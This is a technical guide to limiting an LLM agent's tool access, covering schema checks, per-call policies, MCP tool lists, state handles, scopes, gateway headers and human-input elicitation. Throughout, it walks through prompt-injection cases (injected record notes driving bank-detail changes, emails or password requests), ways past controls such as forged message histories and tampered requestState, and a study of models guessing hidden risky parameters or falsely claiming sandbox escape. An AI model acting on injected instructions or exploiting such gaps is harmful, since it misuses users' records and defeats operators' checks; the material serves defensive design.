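`fits_schema` has to reject calls with extra arguments as well as calls with missing or malformed ones, because a function sometimes accepts arguments that aren't in its schema. The firm's `send_email`, for example, might be an old function with a `bcc` argument for blind copies, which the programmer left out of the schema. If the executor passes on every argument it receives, the model can use `bcc` by guessing that it exists.

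*HALLPERM*, a paper by Alam, Ahad and colleagues for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tested how often models make such guesses. The researchers wrote six imaginary tools. Five had risky hidden parameters, such as `delete` for a file manager, `sandbox` for a code runner and `bcc` for a messaging tool. The sixth, a weather tool, had none and served as a control. Each task called for something that only a hidden parameter could do. The researchers gave the tasks to 16 models in four wordings and under two system prompts, for a total of 768 trials. One prompt told the model to try its best even if the tool lacked the necessary parameter, and the other forbade undocumented parameters.

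The models sent a risky hidden parameter in six calls, or 0.78 per cent of the trials. Under the first system prompt, only three small open models did so: Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. None of the eight commercial models did. But each model had only 20 tasks with a risky parameter under that prompt, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of several per cent.

The rate fell from 0.93 to 0.60 per cent under the stricter prompt. Alam and colleagues call this a reduction of about 35 per cent, but the difference is one or two calls and could easily be chance. The host can get a firmer guarantee by rejecting undocumented arguments in code. Anthropic's strict mode also blocks them, because it accepts only schemas that forbid extra fields.

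The researchers also found that 65.95 per cent of the responses expressed unsafe intent. They searched each response for phrases such as "admin access" and passed the matches to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the response claimed a forbidden privilege. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B called the code runner with only its documented argument and wrote that the code would run outside the sandbox. The code would have run inside the sandbox, because the model didn't send the parameter needed to run it outside.

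That figure probably overstates the danger. The user had asked for the code to run outside the sandbox, and one of the system prompts encouraged the model to try, so the response may only repeat the request. The researchers also tried each combination only once and didn't run any of the calls. A false claim about the sandbox could mislead a user, but it doesn't give the code any more access.

In a more worrying example of theirs, the user asked Gemma 3 4B to send a copy of a conversation to an outside address without the other person knowing. The model left out the hidden `bcc` parameter and sent a summary as a normal message, using only the documented recipient and text fields. Every argument fitted the schema, but the message would still have disclosed the conversation. A schema defines the format of a valid address, so the host needs a separate rule for who may receive the message.

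### Reading one record and writing to another

For the record-keeping agent, those rules could look like this:

```python
POLICY = {
    "get_record":    lambda a, s: a["record_id"] == s["open_record"],
    "update_record": lambda a, s: a["record_id"] == s["open_record"]
                                  and a["field"] in {"address", "phone"},
    "send_email":    lambda a, s: a["to"] == s["customer_email"],
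}
```

Here `a` stands for the arguments and `s` for the host's state. The host sets `open_record` and copies the customer's email address when the staff member opens a case, and the model can't change either. These rules would refuse the call that changed the bank details on record 4127, whether it came from a dishonest employee, an injected note or a mistake. They would also refuse any write to record 4128 while Ms Okafor's case is open. They would not catch a wrong house number in her new address.

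If a programmer adds a tool without writing a rule for it, the lookup in `POLICY` fails and the call doesn't run. The rules also depend on one another. If the firm later let the agent edit the email field, and the host read the address from the record each time, the model could enter a new address and then send mail to it.

Microsoft uses a weaker rule in the sample that goes with its tool-unlocking example. That example adds `update_record` after the model has read any record, so the model can read 4127 and write to 4128. The second sample registers both tools from the start and checks the record number before each update. In shortened form:

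```python
_last_fetched_id = None          # get_record sets this

async def enforce_read_before_write(context, call_next):
    if context.function.name == "update_record":
        if context.arguments.get("record_id") != _last_fetched_id:
            context.result = "Error: fetch this record first."
            return
    await call_next()
```

When the model fetches record 4127, `get_record` stores that number in `_last_fetched_id`. If the model then requests an update to record 4128, the function sees that the numbers differ, sets the tool's result to an error message and returns without calling `call_next`, so the update never runs. If the model requests an update to 4127, the numbers match and the update goes ahead.

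This catches a model that picks the neighbouring record by mistake. It does little against an injected instruction, because the model can follow the instruction in the full error message to fetch the other record first, then repeat the update. Unlike the rule with `open_record`, Microsoft's rule controls only the order of the calls, not which customer's record the agent may touch.

The variable itself causes another problem when two people use the agent at once. Microsoft doesn't discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from the code. `_last_fetched_id` belongs to the Python module, and a process normally has one copy of each module. If a single web server process handles two staff members, their runs share the variable:

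| Step | First user's run | Second user's run | `_last_fetched_id` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches 4127 | | 4127 |
| 2 | | Fetches 4128 | 4128 |
| 3 | Requests an update to 4127, and the check refuses it | | 4128 |
| 4 | Requests an update to 4128, and the check passes it | | 4128 |

The first user's agent has read 4127 but never opened 4128, so the check is wrong both times. The refusal in step 3 is only a nuisance, and somebody will probably report it. The update in step 4 raises no error, even though the first user's agent is changing a record it has never read.

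`_last_fetched_id` also keeps its value after a run ends, even though Microsoft's framework resets the tool list with every new run. The next run can therefore skip the fetch and update whichever record anybody fetched last. A smaller flaw exists before the first fetch, when the variable is still `None`. If the sample can't read the arguments in the form it expects, it sets the requested number to `None` as well, so the two match and the update passes.

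A short teaching sample doesn't need to handle all this, but programmers tend to copy such samples. Storing the number with its run fixes the problem. In LangGraph, the hook receives the current graph's state, so each staff member's run can have its own `open_record`.

### Checking where the call came from

The last test in `reason_to_refuse` checks whether a recorded reply from the model contains this call. The test is useful because an executor usually accepts a call from any code that can reach it. For example, LangChain documents a way to pass `ToolNode` a list of tool names and arguments directly, without any messages. This input is intended for testing and for calls made by a program, and `ToolNode` runs the calls even though no model produced them.

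The message history isn't reliable evidence either. Czapla's tests with Gemini and Grok used a history containing a tool call the model had never made. Some chat programs keep the conversation in the user's browser and send it all back with each new message. If the host accepts that copy, a user can add a fake model reply that calls `update_record` instead of persuading the model to call it, and an executor that runs the calls in the last message will run it.

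To prevent this, the host can record the identifier, name and arguments of every tool call as it arrives from the provider, in a table (`pending` in the outline) that only this part of the program can write to. Before running a call, the executor looks for an entry that matches all three and removes it, so the same call can't run twice. LangGraph's shared state would be a poor place for the table because any node can write to it.

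A matching entry proves only that the model requested the call. If an injected note in Ms Okafor's record causes the model to request an email, the request passes this test because it comes from a genuine reply. The rule on recipients then has to block it.

In some agents, the model's replies contain no tool calls to record. Both answers in the forum thread on `ToolNode` suggest a design in which the model writes a plan as structured data and the host's code turns each step into a tool call. The tool names in such a plan are ordinary text, so the provider's restrictions on tool names don't apply. One answer recommends checking that each name exists in the program's registry before running the step. That catches invented names but would let `update_record` through in the reading phase, so the host should check each name against A(p) instead. It should also save the plan when the model produces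 it and compare each call with the matching step in the saved plan.

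## How MCP servers and clients limit the tools on offer

When the firm's records are accessed through an MCP server, two programs control the model's access to tools. The server selects which tools to list for the host, and the host selects which of those to show the model. The server then determines whether to carry out each call.

### From tools/list to tools/call

The client asks for the tools with a `tools/list` request. Without the parameter schemas, the reply for the record-keeping agent might look like this:

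```json
{
  "tools": [
    {"name": "get_record", "description": "Return a customer's record"},
    {"name": "update_record", "description": "Change one field in a record"},
    {"name": "send_email", "description": "Send a message to an address"}
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The July 2026 revision added the last two fields, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. `ttlMs` is how long the client can treat the list as fresh, here five minutes. `cacheScope` determines whether shared caches between client and server may also store the list. A server that lists different tools for different users should set it to `private`, since a trainee could otherwise receive a manager's list.

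The host picks the current phase's tools from this list, as it would with its own functions, and describes them to the model. If the model calls `update_record`, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_record",
            "arguments": {"record_id": "4127", "field": "phone",
                          "value": "020 7946 0011"}}}
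```

The server then runs the tool or returns an error.

| Where a tool can be withheld | What the decision can use | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The server's list | The user's identity and permissions | A call to the unlisted name, if the server doesn't check calls |
| The host's selection | The phase and the open case | A call the model makes anyway, if the host has no execution check |
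| The server's decision on the call | The user's permissions, the arguments and the server's own data | Any harmful call that this user is entitled to make |

A server that leaves `update_record` off the list may still run it if a client calls it. The Model Context Protocol has an error for unknown tools and a general requirement for access controls, but its rules for tools don't explicitly require a server to refuse calls to every tool it left off a caller's list. The safest design uses the same function to decide which tools to list and which calls to run. In Czapla's test with GitHub's server, only the host had withheld `get_me`, so the server ran it as usual.

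MCP tool names are unique only within one server. If a host connected to several servers permits `get_record` by name alone, any of them can offer a tool with that name, and it will pass the filter. The specification recommends adding a prefix that identifies the server. The host should choose this prefix itself, because two servers can give themselves the same name.

### Why a call can no longer reveal another tool

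Under the previous revision, a client opened a connection with an `initialize` request. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then had to send with every later request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server could store the session's current phase under that identifier. For example, it could list only `get_record` at first, note when the client called it, and add `update_record` the next time the client asked for the list of tools.

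The July revision removed sessions and ruled out this design. A server's tool list may change over time and vary with the request's authorization, but it must not vary by connection or "as a side effect of other requests on the connection." So calling `get_record` must not add tools to the list the client next fetches with the same access token.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind this change, argues that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one for as long as they ran, and web clients typically started one per page load. A session would therefore have been a poor place to keep a phase. In ChatGPT, the record-keeping agent would have gone back to reading after each call. In a desktop program, fetching Ms Okafor's record would have unlocked `update_record` in every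 other conversation in the same window.

His other main argument is that clients can cache tool lists that don't depend on the session. While any server could tie its list to a session, a client had to fetch the list again for each new session. An agent that starts 20 subagents, each connected to five servers, would make 100 list requests. With lists that don't depend on the session, it makes five and shares the results among the subagents.

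Few servers will need to change much. Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90 per cent, the application never referred to the session identifier, and only 2.5 per cent stored application state under it. The survey probably undercounts servers that remember earlier calls, because many run as a local process that exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output (stdio), and these never had session identifiers. Such a server can still keep a phase in memory, but Alexander advises against this because hosts differ in how long they keep the process running.

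A server that depends on sessions can also stay on the older version of the protocol, and a client that supports both versions will use the older one with that server. A tool list may therefore still grow after a call, so the host should apply its own filter each time it fetches the list.

### Where to keep the phase instead

The simplest replacement is to keep the phase in the host. The server lists all three tools from the start, and the host shows the model only those in A(p) and refuses calls to the rest. This is enough if the firm's own agent is the only program that uses the server. But another host, such as a desktop assistant that an employee connects to it, would not apply the firm's phases.

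If the rule has to hold for every host, the server must check it on each call. Alexander gives the example of a database server that used to list its `query` tool only after a call to `connect_database`. Under the new rules, it lists `query` from the start but requires a `connection_id`, which only `connect_database` can supply. The server rejects any query without a valid ID and returns an error with instructions for the model to connect first.

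Alexander's proposal also seems to allow a phase to change outside the protocol. The staff member could click a button in the firm's case-management system, and the server would then list `update_record` for her. No MCP request would have caused the change, and the proposal doesn't restrict other reasons for a list to change over time. But the list would be the same in all her conversations, so this works only if she handles one case at a time.

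### State handles

The `connection_id` is a state handle, an identifier that a server creates for something it needs to remember and that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For the record-keeping agent, `get_record` could return a handle along with the record, and `update_record` could take that handle instead of a record number:

```python
def get_record(record_id, user):
    if not may_read(user, record_id):
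        return error("You may not read this record.")
    edit_id = new_random_id()
    EDITS[(user, edit_id)] = Edit(record_id, expires=one_hour_from_now())
    return load(record_id), edit_id

def update_record(edit_id, field, value, user):
    edit = EDITS.get((user, edit_id))
    if edit is None or edit.expired():
        return error("Unknown or expired edit. Call get_record first.")
    if not may_write(user, edit.record_id):
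        return error("You may not change this record.")
    save(edit.record_id, field, value)
```

The server takes `user` from the verified access token, and the model supplies the other arguments. Suppose the model fetches record 4127 and receives the handle `edit_9c41`. When it calls `update_record` with this handle, the server looks up the record number in its own table, so the model cannot use the handle to write to record 4128. Each table entry belongs to one user, so two staff members can't overwrite each other's state, as they could with the shared variable in Microsoft's sample.

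For servers with authenticated users, the Model Context Protocol describes a handle as "a name, not a capability." In computer security, a capability gives whoever holds it the right to use something. The handle only identifies the thing, so the right to use it has to come from elsewhere.

The difference matters because handles appear in the conversation, and people copy conversations. The staff member might paste hers into a support ticket, where a trainee who may only read records finds `edit_9c41` and gives it to his own agent. If the server treated the handle as a capability, the trainee's agent could change Ms Okafor's record. In the code above, the server looks for an entry under both the trainee's name and that handle, and finds none. The trainee could fetch the record himself to get his own handle, but `may_write` would refuse the update. Alexander compares handles to the document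 IDs in Google Docs links, which anyone may see but only people with access can use to open the document.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* prohibits servers with authorization from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing each handle under the user's identity, as the code does. A server without user accounts can check only the handle, so anyone who has the handle can use it. For such servers, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime.

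Models can also copy a handle wrongly or lose it when the host summarises a long conversation. Alexander believes current models reproduce such identifiers reliably, though he cites no test. In this design, a wrong handle almost certainly matches nothing, so the model only has to fetch the record again.

A handle does little against prompt injection. If a note in Ms Okafor's record contains an instruction to change her bank details, the model already has a valid handle and is acting for a user with write access. The handle proves to the server only that this user's agent read the record first. The host still needs its phases and its rule on which fields the agent may change.

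### Scopes and incremental consent

A server can also separate reading from writing by requiring a different scope for each. A scope is a named permission attached to an access token, which the client sends with each request. The firm could define `records:read` for `get_record` and `records:write` for `update_record`.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client obtains these scopes. The first request has no token, so the server refuses it and names the scope it needs, here `records:read`. The client opens the staff member's browser at an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. She logs in and agrees, and the client receives a token that permits reading. If the model later calls `update_record`, the server should answer along these lines:

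```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="records:write"
```

The client then requests a new token with both scopes, which normally brings the staff member back to the browser, and retries the call. This step-up flow, as the specification calls it, lets users grant permissions as the agent needs them instead of all at the start.

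The model can trigger this request but cannot grant it, so the barrier is much firmer than with a loader tool that adds functions whenever the model calls it. Its strength still depends on the authorization server, which the specification requires to interact with the user only "if necessary," so the server might issue the larger token without showing a new consent page. An agent that runs under its own account has no user to ask.

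A poorly configured server can also lead the client to request too much access at the start. If the server refuses a request without naming the scope required, the client should request every scope in the server's published list of supported scopes. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use. If the firm includes `records:write` in it, the staff member may grant write access when she first connects.

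Filtering the tool list by scope can also keep the step-up flow from starting. If the server lists only `get_record` for a read-only token, the model has no description of `update_record` and will seldom call it, so the server will seldom send the refusal that starts the flow. The host can solve this by requesting the scope itself when the staff member clicks the button to start making changes. It asks for `records:write`, then uses the new token to fetch a list that includes `update_record`. This complies with the July revision because the list varies with the authorization on the request.

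Scopes are easier to add than to remove. In the step-up flow, the client combines the scopes it already requested with those the server asks for, to keep its earlier permissions. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by the software company WunderGraph, describes a client that got stuck in an endless loop because it didn't combine scopes and WunderGraph's server asked only for those the current operation needed. But combining scopes means that when the record-keeping agent goes back to reading for the next customer, its token still permits writing. The host could keep the older, read-only token and use it whenever the agent is reading, provided the authorization server hasn't cancelled it.

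A scope such as `records:write` usually covers all the records a user can edit, so it can't replace the check on the open case. A server can also require narrower scopes based on a call's arguments. For example, the firm could require a separate scope for bank details and leave it out of ordinary staff members' tokens.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and this flow applies only to servers that the client reaches over HTTP. A local stdio server should take its credentials from its environment instead, so it has no step-up consent. A server that uses authorization must accept only tokens issued for it. This prevents a malicious server from reusing a client's token at the records server.

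### Annotations and changed descriptions

MCP servers can attach annotations to their tools, including `readOnlyHint`, which indicates that a tool changes nothing. A host that sorts tools into phases automatically could put every tool with this hint in the first phase.

But the server's developer sets the hint, and the protocol doesn't check it against the code. A dishonest developer could mark `update_record` as read-only, and an honest one could copy the hint from another tool by mistake. This is why there is a rule against relying on annotations from untrusted servers. The specification leaves each host to decide which servers to trust. The firm can reasonably rely on annotations from a server that its own staff wrote. With other servers, a host can safely use the hints to tighten a restriction. For example, it can keep any tool without `readOnlyHint` out of the first phase, but a person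 should decide which of the remaining tools to permit.

That decision can go out of date. A server may list a harmless tool when the user first connects and change its description a week later, perhaps adding an instruction for the model to include private data in the arguments. A server that has declared support for change notifications should notify clients that subscribed to them, but a dishonest server can skip the notification. Even when the client receives one, the Model Context Protocol's rules for tools don't require it to ask the user again.

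A host can detect the change by storing a fingerprint of each tool when a person accepts it:

```python
def still_accepted(server_id, tool):
    current = sha256(canonical_json(tool))   # description, schema, annotations
    return ACCEPTED.get((server_id, tool.name)) == current
```

`sha256` turns the whole definition into a short value that changes if any part of it does. The host runs this test each time it fetches the list. If a tool fails, the host hides it until someone has reviewed it. Even a corrected spelling mistake will make a tool fail, so the host should show the reviewer exactly what changed.

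The fingerprint covers only the description. The operator of a remote server can replace the code behind `get_record` without changing its definition, and the host cannot see the replacement.

### Authorizing calls at a gateway

Large organisations often send requests to their servers through a gateway, a program that can block requests before they arrive. It used to have to parse the body of each MCP request to find out which tool the client was calling. Since July 2026, clients that use HTTP must repeat this information in the headers:

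```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_record
```

Suppose the firm has another agent that only compiles reports. The gateway identifies this agent by its credentials, reads the `Mcp-Name` header and allows only calls to `get_record`. It never reads the request body, but it must decrypt the connection because encryption covers the headers too.

But the server runs the tool named in the body. A malicious or faulty client could put `get_record` in the header and `update_record` in the body, and the gateway would let the request through. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that reads the body to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ. The gateway's decision is therefore reliable only if the server makes this check correctly.

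Servers on older versions of the protocol are not required to do this, so the specification recommends that a gateway first check the protocol version header and reject requests that give an older version or none. The gateway must also decode names that contain unusual characters, which clients send in encoded form. Otherwise, a list of permitted tools will wrongly block some calls, and a list of forbidden tools may let a forbidden call through.

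A server can also have clients copy some arguments into headers. If the record number were in a header, the gateway could compare it with the open case, provided it had access to information about that case. But every gateway and logging system along the way can read the headers, so server developers should not choose arguments that contain passwords or personal data.

The maintainers' announcement promotes the headers as a way for gateways to "route and authorize" requests, but the Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), the proposal that introduced them, forbids treating their values as trusted input for security decisions. In practice, a gateway can use a header to refuse a call, but the server still has to check the token because the gateway's approval doesn't prove that the user has permission.

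### Requirements, recommendations and actual behaviour

The specification marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and free choices with MAY. For the controls in this section, they divide as follows:

| Control | Required | Recommended | Left to implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | No variation by connection or because of other requests | A stable order | Which tools each user gets |
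| Tool calls | Servers validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls | Clients ask users to confirm sensitive calls and keep a log | What counts as sensitive |
| Scopes | Servers with authorization accept only their own tokens | Clients request only the scopes they need | Whether to use authorization, and how broad each scope is |
| State handles | Servers with authorization don't accept a handle as authentication | Random handles that expire and belong to one user | Whether to use handles |
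| Annotations | Clients distrust them unless they trust the server | | Which servers to trust |
| Changed descriptions | | Servers that support notifications announce changes to the list | Whether to ask the user again |
| Gateway headers | Servers reject a mismatch with the body | Gateways reject older versions | Which calls a gateway allows |

A given client or server may not comply even with the requirements. Alexander's survey measured how many servers used sessions, not how many comply with the new rules. The maintainers updated their TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries on the day of the release, but developers still have to write the access rules for their own servers.

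User reports suggest that step-up consent didn't work everywhere. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) describes a tool call in the code editor Cursor that needed a scope the user hadn't yet granted. Cursor, in a version from February 2026, showed an error but offered no way to grant the scope, so the user had to log out and start again. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer complained that OpenAI's documentation for app developers and the MCP specification gave different instructions on extra scopes. These are single complaints, and the Cursor report predates the July revision. When users can't grant extra scopes later, developers are also tempted to request every scope at the start, which removes the limit that scopes should provide.

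The firm can test its own server with three checks. If the server follows the July revision and enforces the firm's scopes, it will return the same tool list before and after a call to `get_record`, refuse a call to `update_record` made with a read-only token, and refuse a request whose header and body name different tools.

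## How the host collects human input

A staff member tells the record-keeping agent that Ms Okafor has a new phone number but forgets to include it, so the software has to get it from the user. The model can call a tool that shows the user a question. The host can pause for input at a point its programmer set in the code. Or an MCP server that receives a call without the number can request it through the client.

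| Arrangement | Who decides whether and when to ask | Who writes the question | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-the-user tool | The model | The model | Into the conversation |
| Pause in the host | The host's programmer | The host's programmer | Into the host's state |
| MCP elicitation | The server's developer | The server's developer | Through the client to the server |

The model can still influence an MCP server's question. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has allowed a server to send a question only while it is handling a request from the client, so that a user "is never prompted out of nowhere." But that request may be a tool call that the model made because of an injected note. The server may also copy the call's arguments, which the model wrote, into the question the user sees.

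### Questions that the model writes

In LangGraph, a programmer can put the `interrupt` function inside an ordinary tool, which then pauses the run whenever the model calls it. A general ask-the-user tool takes only a few lines:

```python
@tool
def ask_user(question: str) -> str:
    """Ask the staff member a question and return the answer."""
    return interrupt({"question": question})
```

This tool sends text chosen by the model out of the program, much like `send_email` with a fixed recipient, though a programmer might well allow it in every phase because it changes no records. An injected note could lead the model to ask the staff member for her password, and she would have reason to trust the question because it would appear in the firm's own software. If the question went to a customer through a chat window, the model could include details from someone else's record. If the host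 automatically loads images from web addresses in the question, data could leak without anyone clicking, because the address itself can contain the data.

Whatever the staff member types in reply becomes part of the conversation, so the host sends it to the model's provider and the model can copy it into later tool calls.

Without such a tool, the model can't clear up problems that the programmer didn't foresee. For example, Ms Okafor's record might contain both a mobile number and a landline, and the staff member might not have said which one has changed. The model then has to guess or ask its question in an ordinary answer, which ends the run until the staff member replies.

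The model can also send information out through that ordinary answer, so removing `ask_user` achieves little if the same person reads everything the model writes. Removing it matters more when the questions would go to someone else, or would appear in a dialog box that looks like the host's own.

A compromise is a tool such as `request_value`, whose only argument is a choice between "phone" and "address". The host writes the question for each. The model still determines when to call the tool, but it can't put a customer's details or a request for a password into the question.

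### Pausing a LangGraph run

For a question that the host controls, the programmer puts `interrupt` in a node of the graph:

```python
def ask_phone(state):
    phone = interrupt({"question": "What is the customer's new phone number?",
                       "record_id": state["open_record"]})
    return {"new_phone": phone}

config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "case-831"}}
paused = graph.invoke(first_input, config)
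# ... the staff member answers ...
graph.invoke(Command(resume="020 7946 0011"), config)
```

The host starts the run with a thread identifier, here `case-831`, under which LangGraph stores the run's state. When the run reaches `ask_phone`, `interrupt` raises an exception. LangGraph catches it, and the checkpointer saves the graph's state as a checkpoint. LangGraph then returns the value passed to `interrupt`, called the payload, to the code that started the run. With `invoke`, the payload appears in the result under the key `__interrupt__`. It has to be data that JSON can represent, so it can't contain a function, for example.

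The run then waits, indefinitely according to LangChain, until the host calls the graph again with `Command(resume=...)`. If the checkpointer writes to a database, the host program can shut down overnight and continue the case in the morning. The host must give the same thread identifier, since a new one starts an empty run. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs `ask_phone` again from its first line, and this time `interrupt` returns the phone number instead of raising an exception.

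`interrupt` pauses the graph by raising an exception, so ordinary error handling can suppress the pause. LangChain warns programmers not to wrap `interrupt` in a bare `try`/`except`, which catches every exception. If a node did this, logged the exception as an error and continued, it would make the update without waiting for the staff member.

### Why code before the pause runs twice

The checkpoint doesn't record how far a node had got. Suppose the programmer writes a node that tells the customer about the change before it asks for the number:

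```python
def change_phone(state):
    send_email(state["customer_email"], "We are changing your phone number.")
    phone = interrupt("What is the new phone number?")
    update_record(state["open_record"], "phone", phone)
    return {"new_phone": phone}
```

1. The run reaches `change_phone`, and `send_email` sends Ms Okafor a message.
2. `interrupt` raises its exception. LangGraph saves the state and returns the question to the host.
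3. The staff member types the number, and the host resumes the run with it.
4. LangGraph starts `change_phone` again from the first line, so `send_email` sends Ms Okafor a second message.
5. `interrupt` returns the number.
6. `update_record` changes the record once.

The programmer can fix this by moving the email below the pause or into a separate node. LangChain also recommends idempotent operations, which have the same effect however many times they run, such as setting a phone number. Sending an email isn't idempotent. Even if the email comes after the pause, the node can fail between sending it and finishing, and a retry would send it again.

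The restart can also affect `ask_user`. If the model calls both `send_email` and `ask_user` in one reply, and a single run of a tool node handles both calls, the whole node should restart after the user answers and could send the email twice. LangChain doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from its rule about restarts. Limiting the model to one call per reply avoids the problem.

If one node asks two questions, an answer can also go to the wrong question, so asking one question per node is safer. LangGraph matches answers to `interrupt` calls by their order. Suppose a node asks for a phone number if the record has none, and then asks for an address. While the node is paused at the first question, a colleague adds the phone number to the record. After the staff member types the number, the node restarts, reads the record again, skips the phone question, and takes the phone number as the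 address.

### Checking the form of an answer

By default, LangGraph accepts any resume value that can be written as JSON. Since version 1.2.12, a programmer can give `interrupt` a `response_schema` that describes the expected answer, and the program that displays the question can build a form from it.

If the programmer writes the schema as a Python type, such as a model class from the Pydantic library, LangGraph validates the answer (the resume value) against it. If the answer doesn't fit, LangGraph raises an error, and the host can resume the same thread with a corrected value. If the schema is a JSON Schema dictionary, LangGraph publishes it unchanged and doesn't validate the answer.

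The form can look identical on the staff member's screen whether the schema is a Pydantic class or a dictionary. Suppose the schema has one true-or-false field, `approved`, and a faulty web page sends the text `"false"` instead of the value `False`. Pydantic's default rules convert the text to `False`, but with a dictionary the text reaches the node unchanged. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a line such as `if answer["approved"]:` would allow a change that the staff member had refused.

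LangChain's ready-made middleware for reviewing tool calls uses typed schemas too. As of version 1.4.6 of the `langchain` package, it has an optional mode that pauses separately for each call and lists the decisions the reviewer may make. The reviewer can edit the arguments but can't switch to a different tool. By default, the middleware still groups several calls into one pause.

The host may need to ask again even after an answer passes validation, for instance if a number has the right format but too few digits. LangChain recommends storing the new question in the graph's state, returning from the node and using a conditional edge to run the node again. A loop inside the node would work badly, since every resumption replays all the earlier rounds.

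### Elicitation through MCP

If the firm's records are behind an MCP server, the server can request the missing number itself. Suppose its version of `update_record` allows the model to leave out the value. The model calls the tool for record 4127 and the `phone` field, and the client forwards the call as request 1. Under the July 2026 revision, the server replies with an input-required result:

```json
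{"id": 1,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "new_phone": {
       "method": "elicitation/create",
       "params": {
         "mode": "form",
         "message": "What is the customer's new phone number?",
         "requestedSchema": {
           "type": "object",
           "properties": {"phone": {"type": "string"}},
           "required": ["phone"]}}}},
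   "requestState": "v1.8fK2..."}}
```

This reply ends request 1. The client builds a form from the schema, and its interface has to make clear which server wants the information. The staff member fills in the form, and the client sends the original call again with her answer attached:

```json
{"id": 2,
 "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "update_record",
   "arguments": {"record_id": "4127", "field": "phone"},
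   "inputResponses": {
     "new_phone": {"action": "accept",
                   "content": {"phone": "020 7946 0011"}}},
   "requestState": "v1.8fK2..."}}
```

The server now has everything it needs, so it updates the record and returns an ordinary result. The model doesn't have to take part between the two requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* allows servers to ask for input this way only in response to tool calls and requests for prompts or resources, so a server can't present a form when the client fetches the list of tools.

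In the previous revision, the server sent its question as a separate request and kept the original call open while it waited. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Körbächer (2026) explains that developers now have to restructure such code, because the server's function starts again from the top on the retry. If the function sent an email before returning its question, it would therefore send the email twice, as in LangGraph.

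LangGraph keeps the paused state in the host's checkpointer. An MCP server can instead put the data it needs for the retry in `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged and must not try to read. Any copy of the server can then handle the retry. But a malicious client could alter the state while holding it. If the state simply recorded that the user had confirmed a change, the client could forge that record and skip the question.

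The specification therefore requires servers to treat `requestState` as if an attacker controlled it. If `requestState` affects access or what the server does, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any altered copy. The server should also put the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call in the protected text, so that nobody can reuse it for another account or record. These measures don't stop the same user's client from sending a valid retry twice, so for a tool like `send_email`, the server has to keep its own list of completed requests.

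The protocol's official Python library does most of this automatically. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to that library, the standard server encrypts the state and by default gives the user ten minutes to answer each round. For questions that the library manages, the server also ties each answer to the exact wording the client received. If the firm changes the question while the staff member is typing, the server sends the new question instead of using her answer to the old one. The library's low-level server leaves the state unprotected until the developer turns protection on.

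Some clients can't show the user a question. Each request lists the kinds of elicitation that the client supports, and servers must not use any others. Körbächer recommends that a server refuse cleanly when a destructive operation needs an answer that the client can't collect. The records server would then leave the phone number unchanged and return an error.

A host built on LangGraph can combine elicitation with its own pauses. LangChain's MCP adapter, still in beta, turns a server's question into an `interrupt`, so the staff member can answer it in the same place as the host's questions. Conversely, when a LangGraph agent is offered as an MCP tool, LangChain's server software turns the agent's text questions into forms for clients that support the July revision.

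### Accept, decline and cancel

Each reply to an elicitation includes one of three actions. `accept` means the user submitted the form, `decline` means she explicitly refused, and `cancel` means she dismissed the question without choosing, for example by pressing Escape. A client can also report `cancel` because a browser failed to load. The server may reasonably repeat the question after a cancellation, but after a refusal it should offer an alternative or stop. It has no answer in either case, so it shouldn't write to the record.

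Programmers can easily misread `accept` as "yes". The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, another guide to the Python library, has an example tool that deletes a folder. If the folder contains files, the server sends a form with one true-or-false field, `ok`. A user who submits the form with `ok` set to false has accepted the request for information but refused the deletion. The example checks both the action and the field, because code that checked only for `accept` would delete the files despite the refusal.

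In the same example, the model supplies the folder's path, and the library fills in the confirmation from the user's reply. The confirmation isn't part of the tool's input schema. An ordinary `confirmed` argument would give much weaker protection, because the model could set it to true without asking the user.

### Forms and web pages

The form above uses form mode, where the answer passes through the client. Form schemas allow only simple fields, such as text, numbers and choices from a list. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from using form mode to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Servers may request a phone number, but the user must be able to review her answer and decline.

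To collect secrets, a server must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page. Suppose `send_email` needs permission to send from the staff member's account with an outside mail company. The records server returns the address of a page on the firm's website. The client shows her the full address and opens it only if she agrees. She then logs in with the mail company in her browser, and the server receives and stores an access token. Neither her password nor the token passes through the client or the model.

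To maintain this separation, the client must not fetch the address in advance, and must open the page so that neither the client nor the model can read what the user types. An agent that can control the user's browser or view the user's screen would break the separation, even if the protocol messages contained no secrets.

| | Form mode | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user answers | In a form that the client displays | On a web page |
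| What the client receives | The answer | Only her consent to open the page |
| What `accept` means | She submitted the form | She agreed to open the page |
| Suitable for | A phone number or a choice | A password, a payment or access to an outside account |

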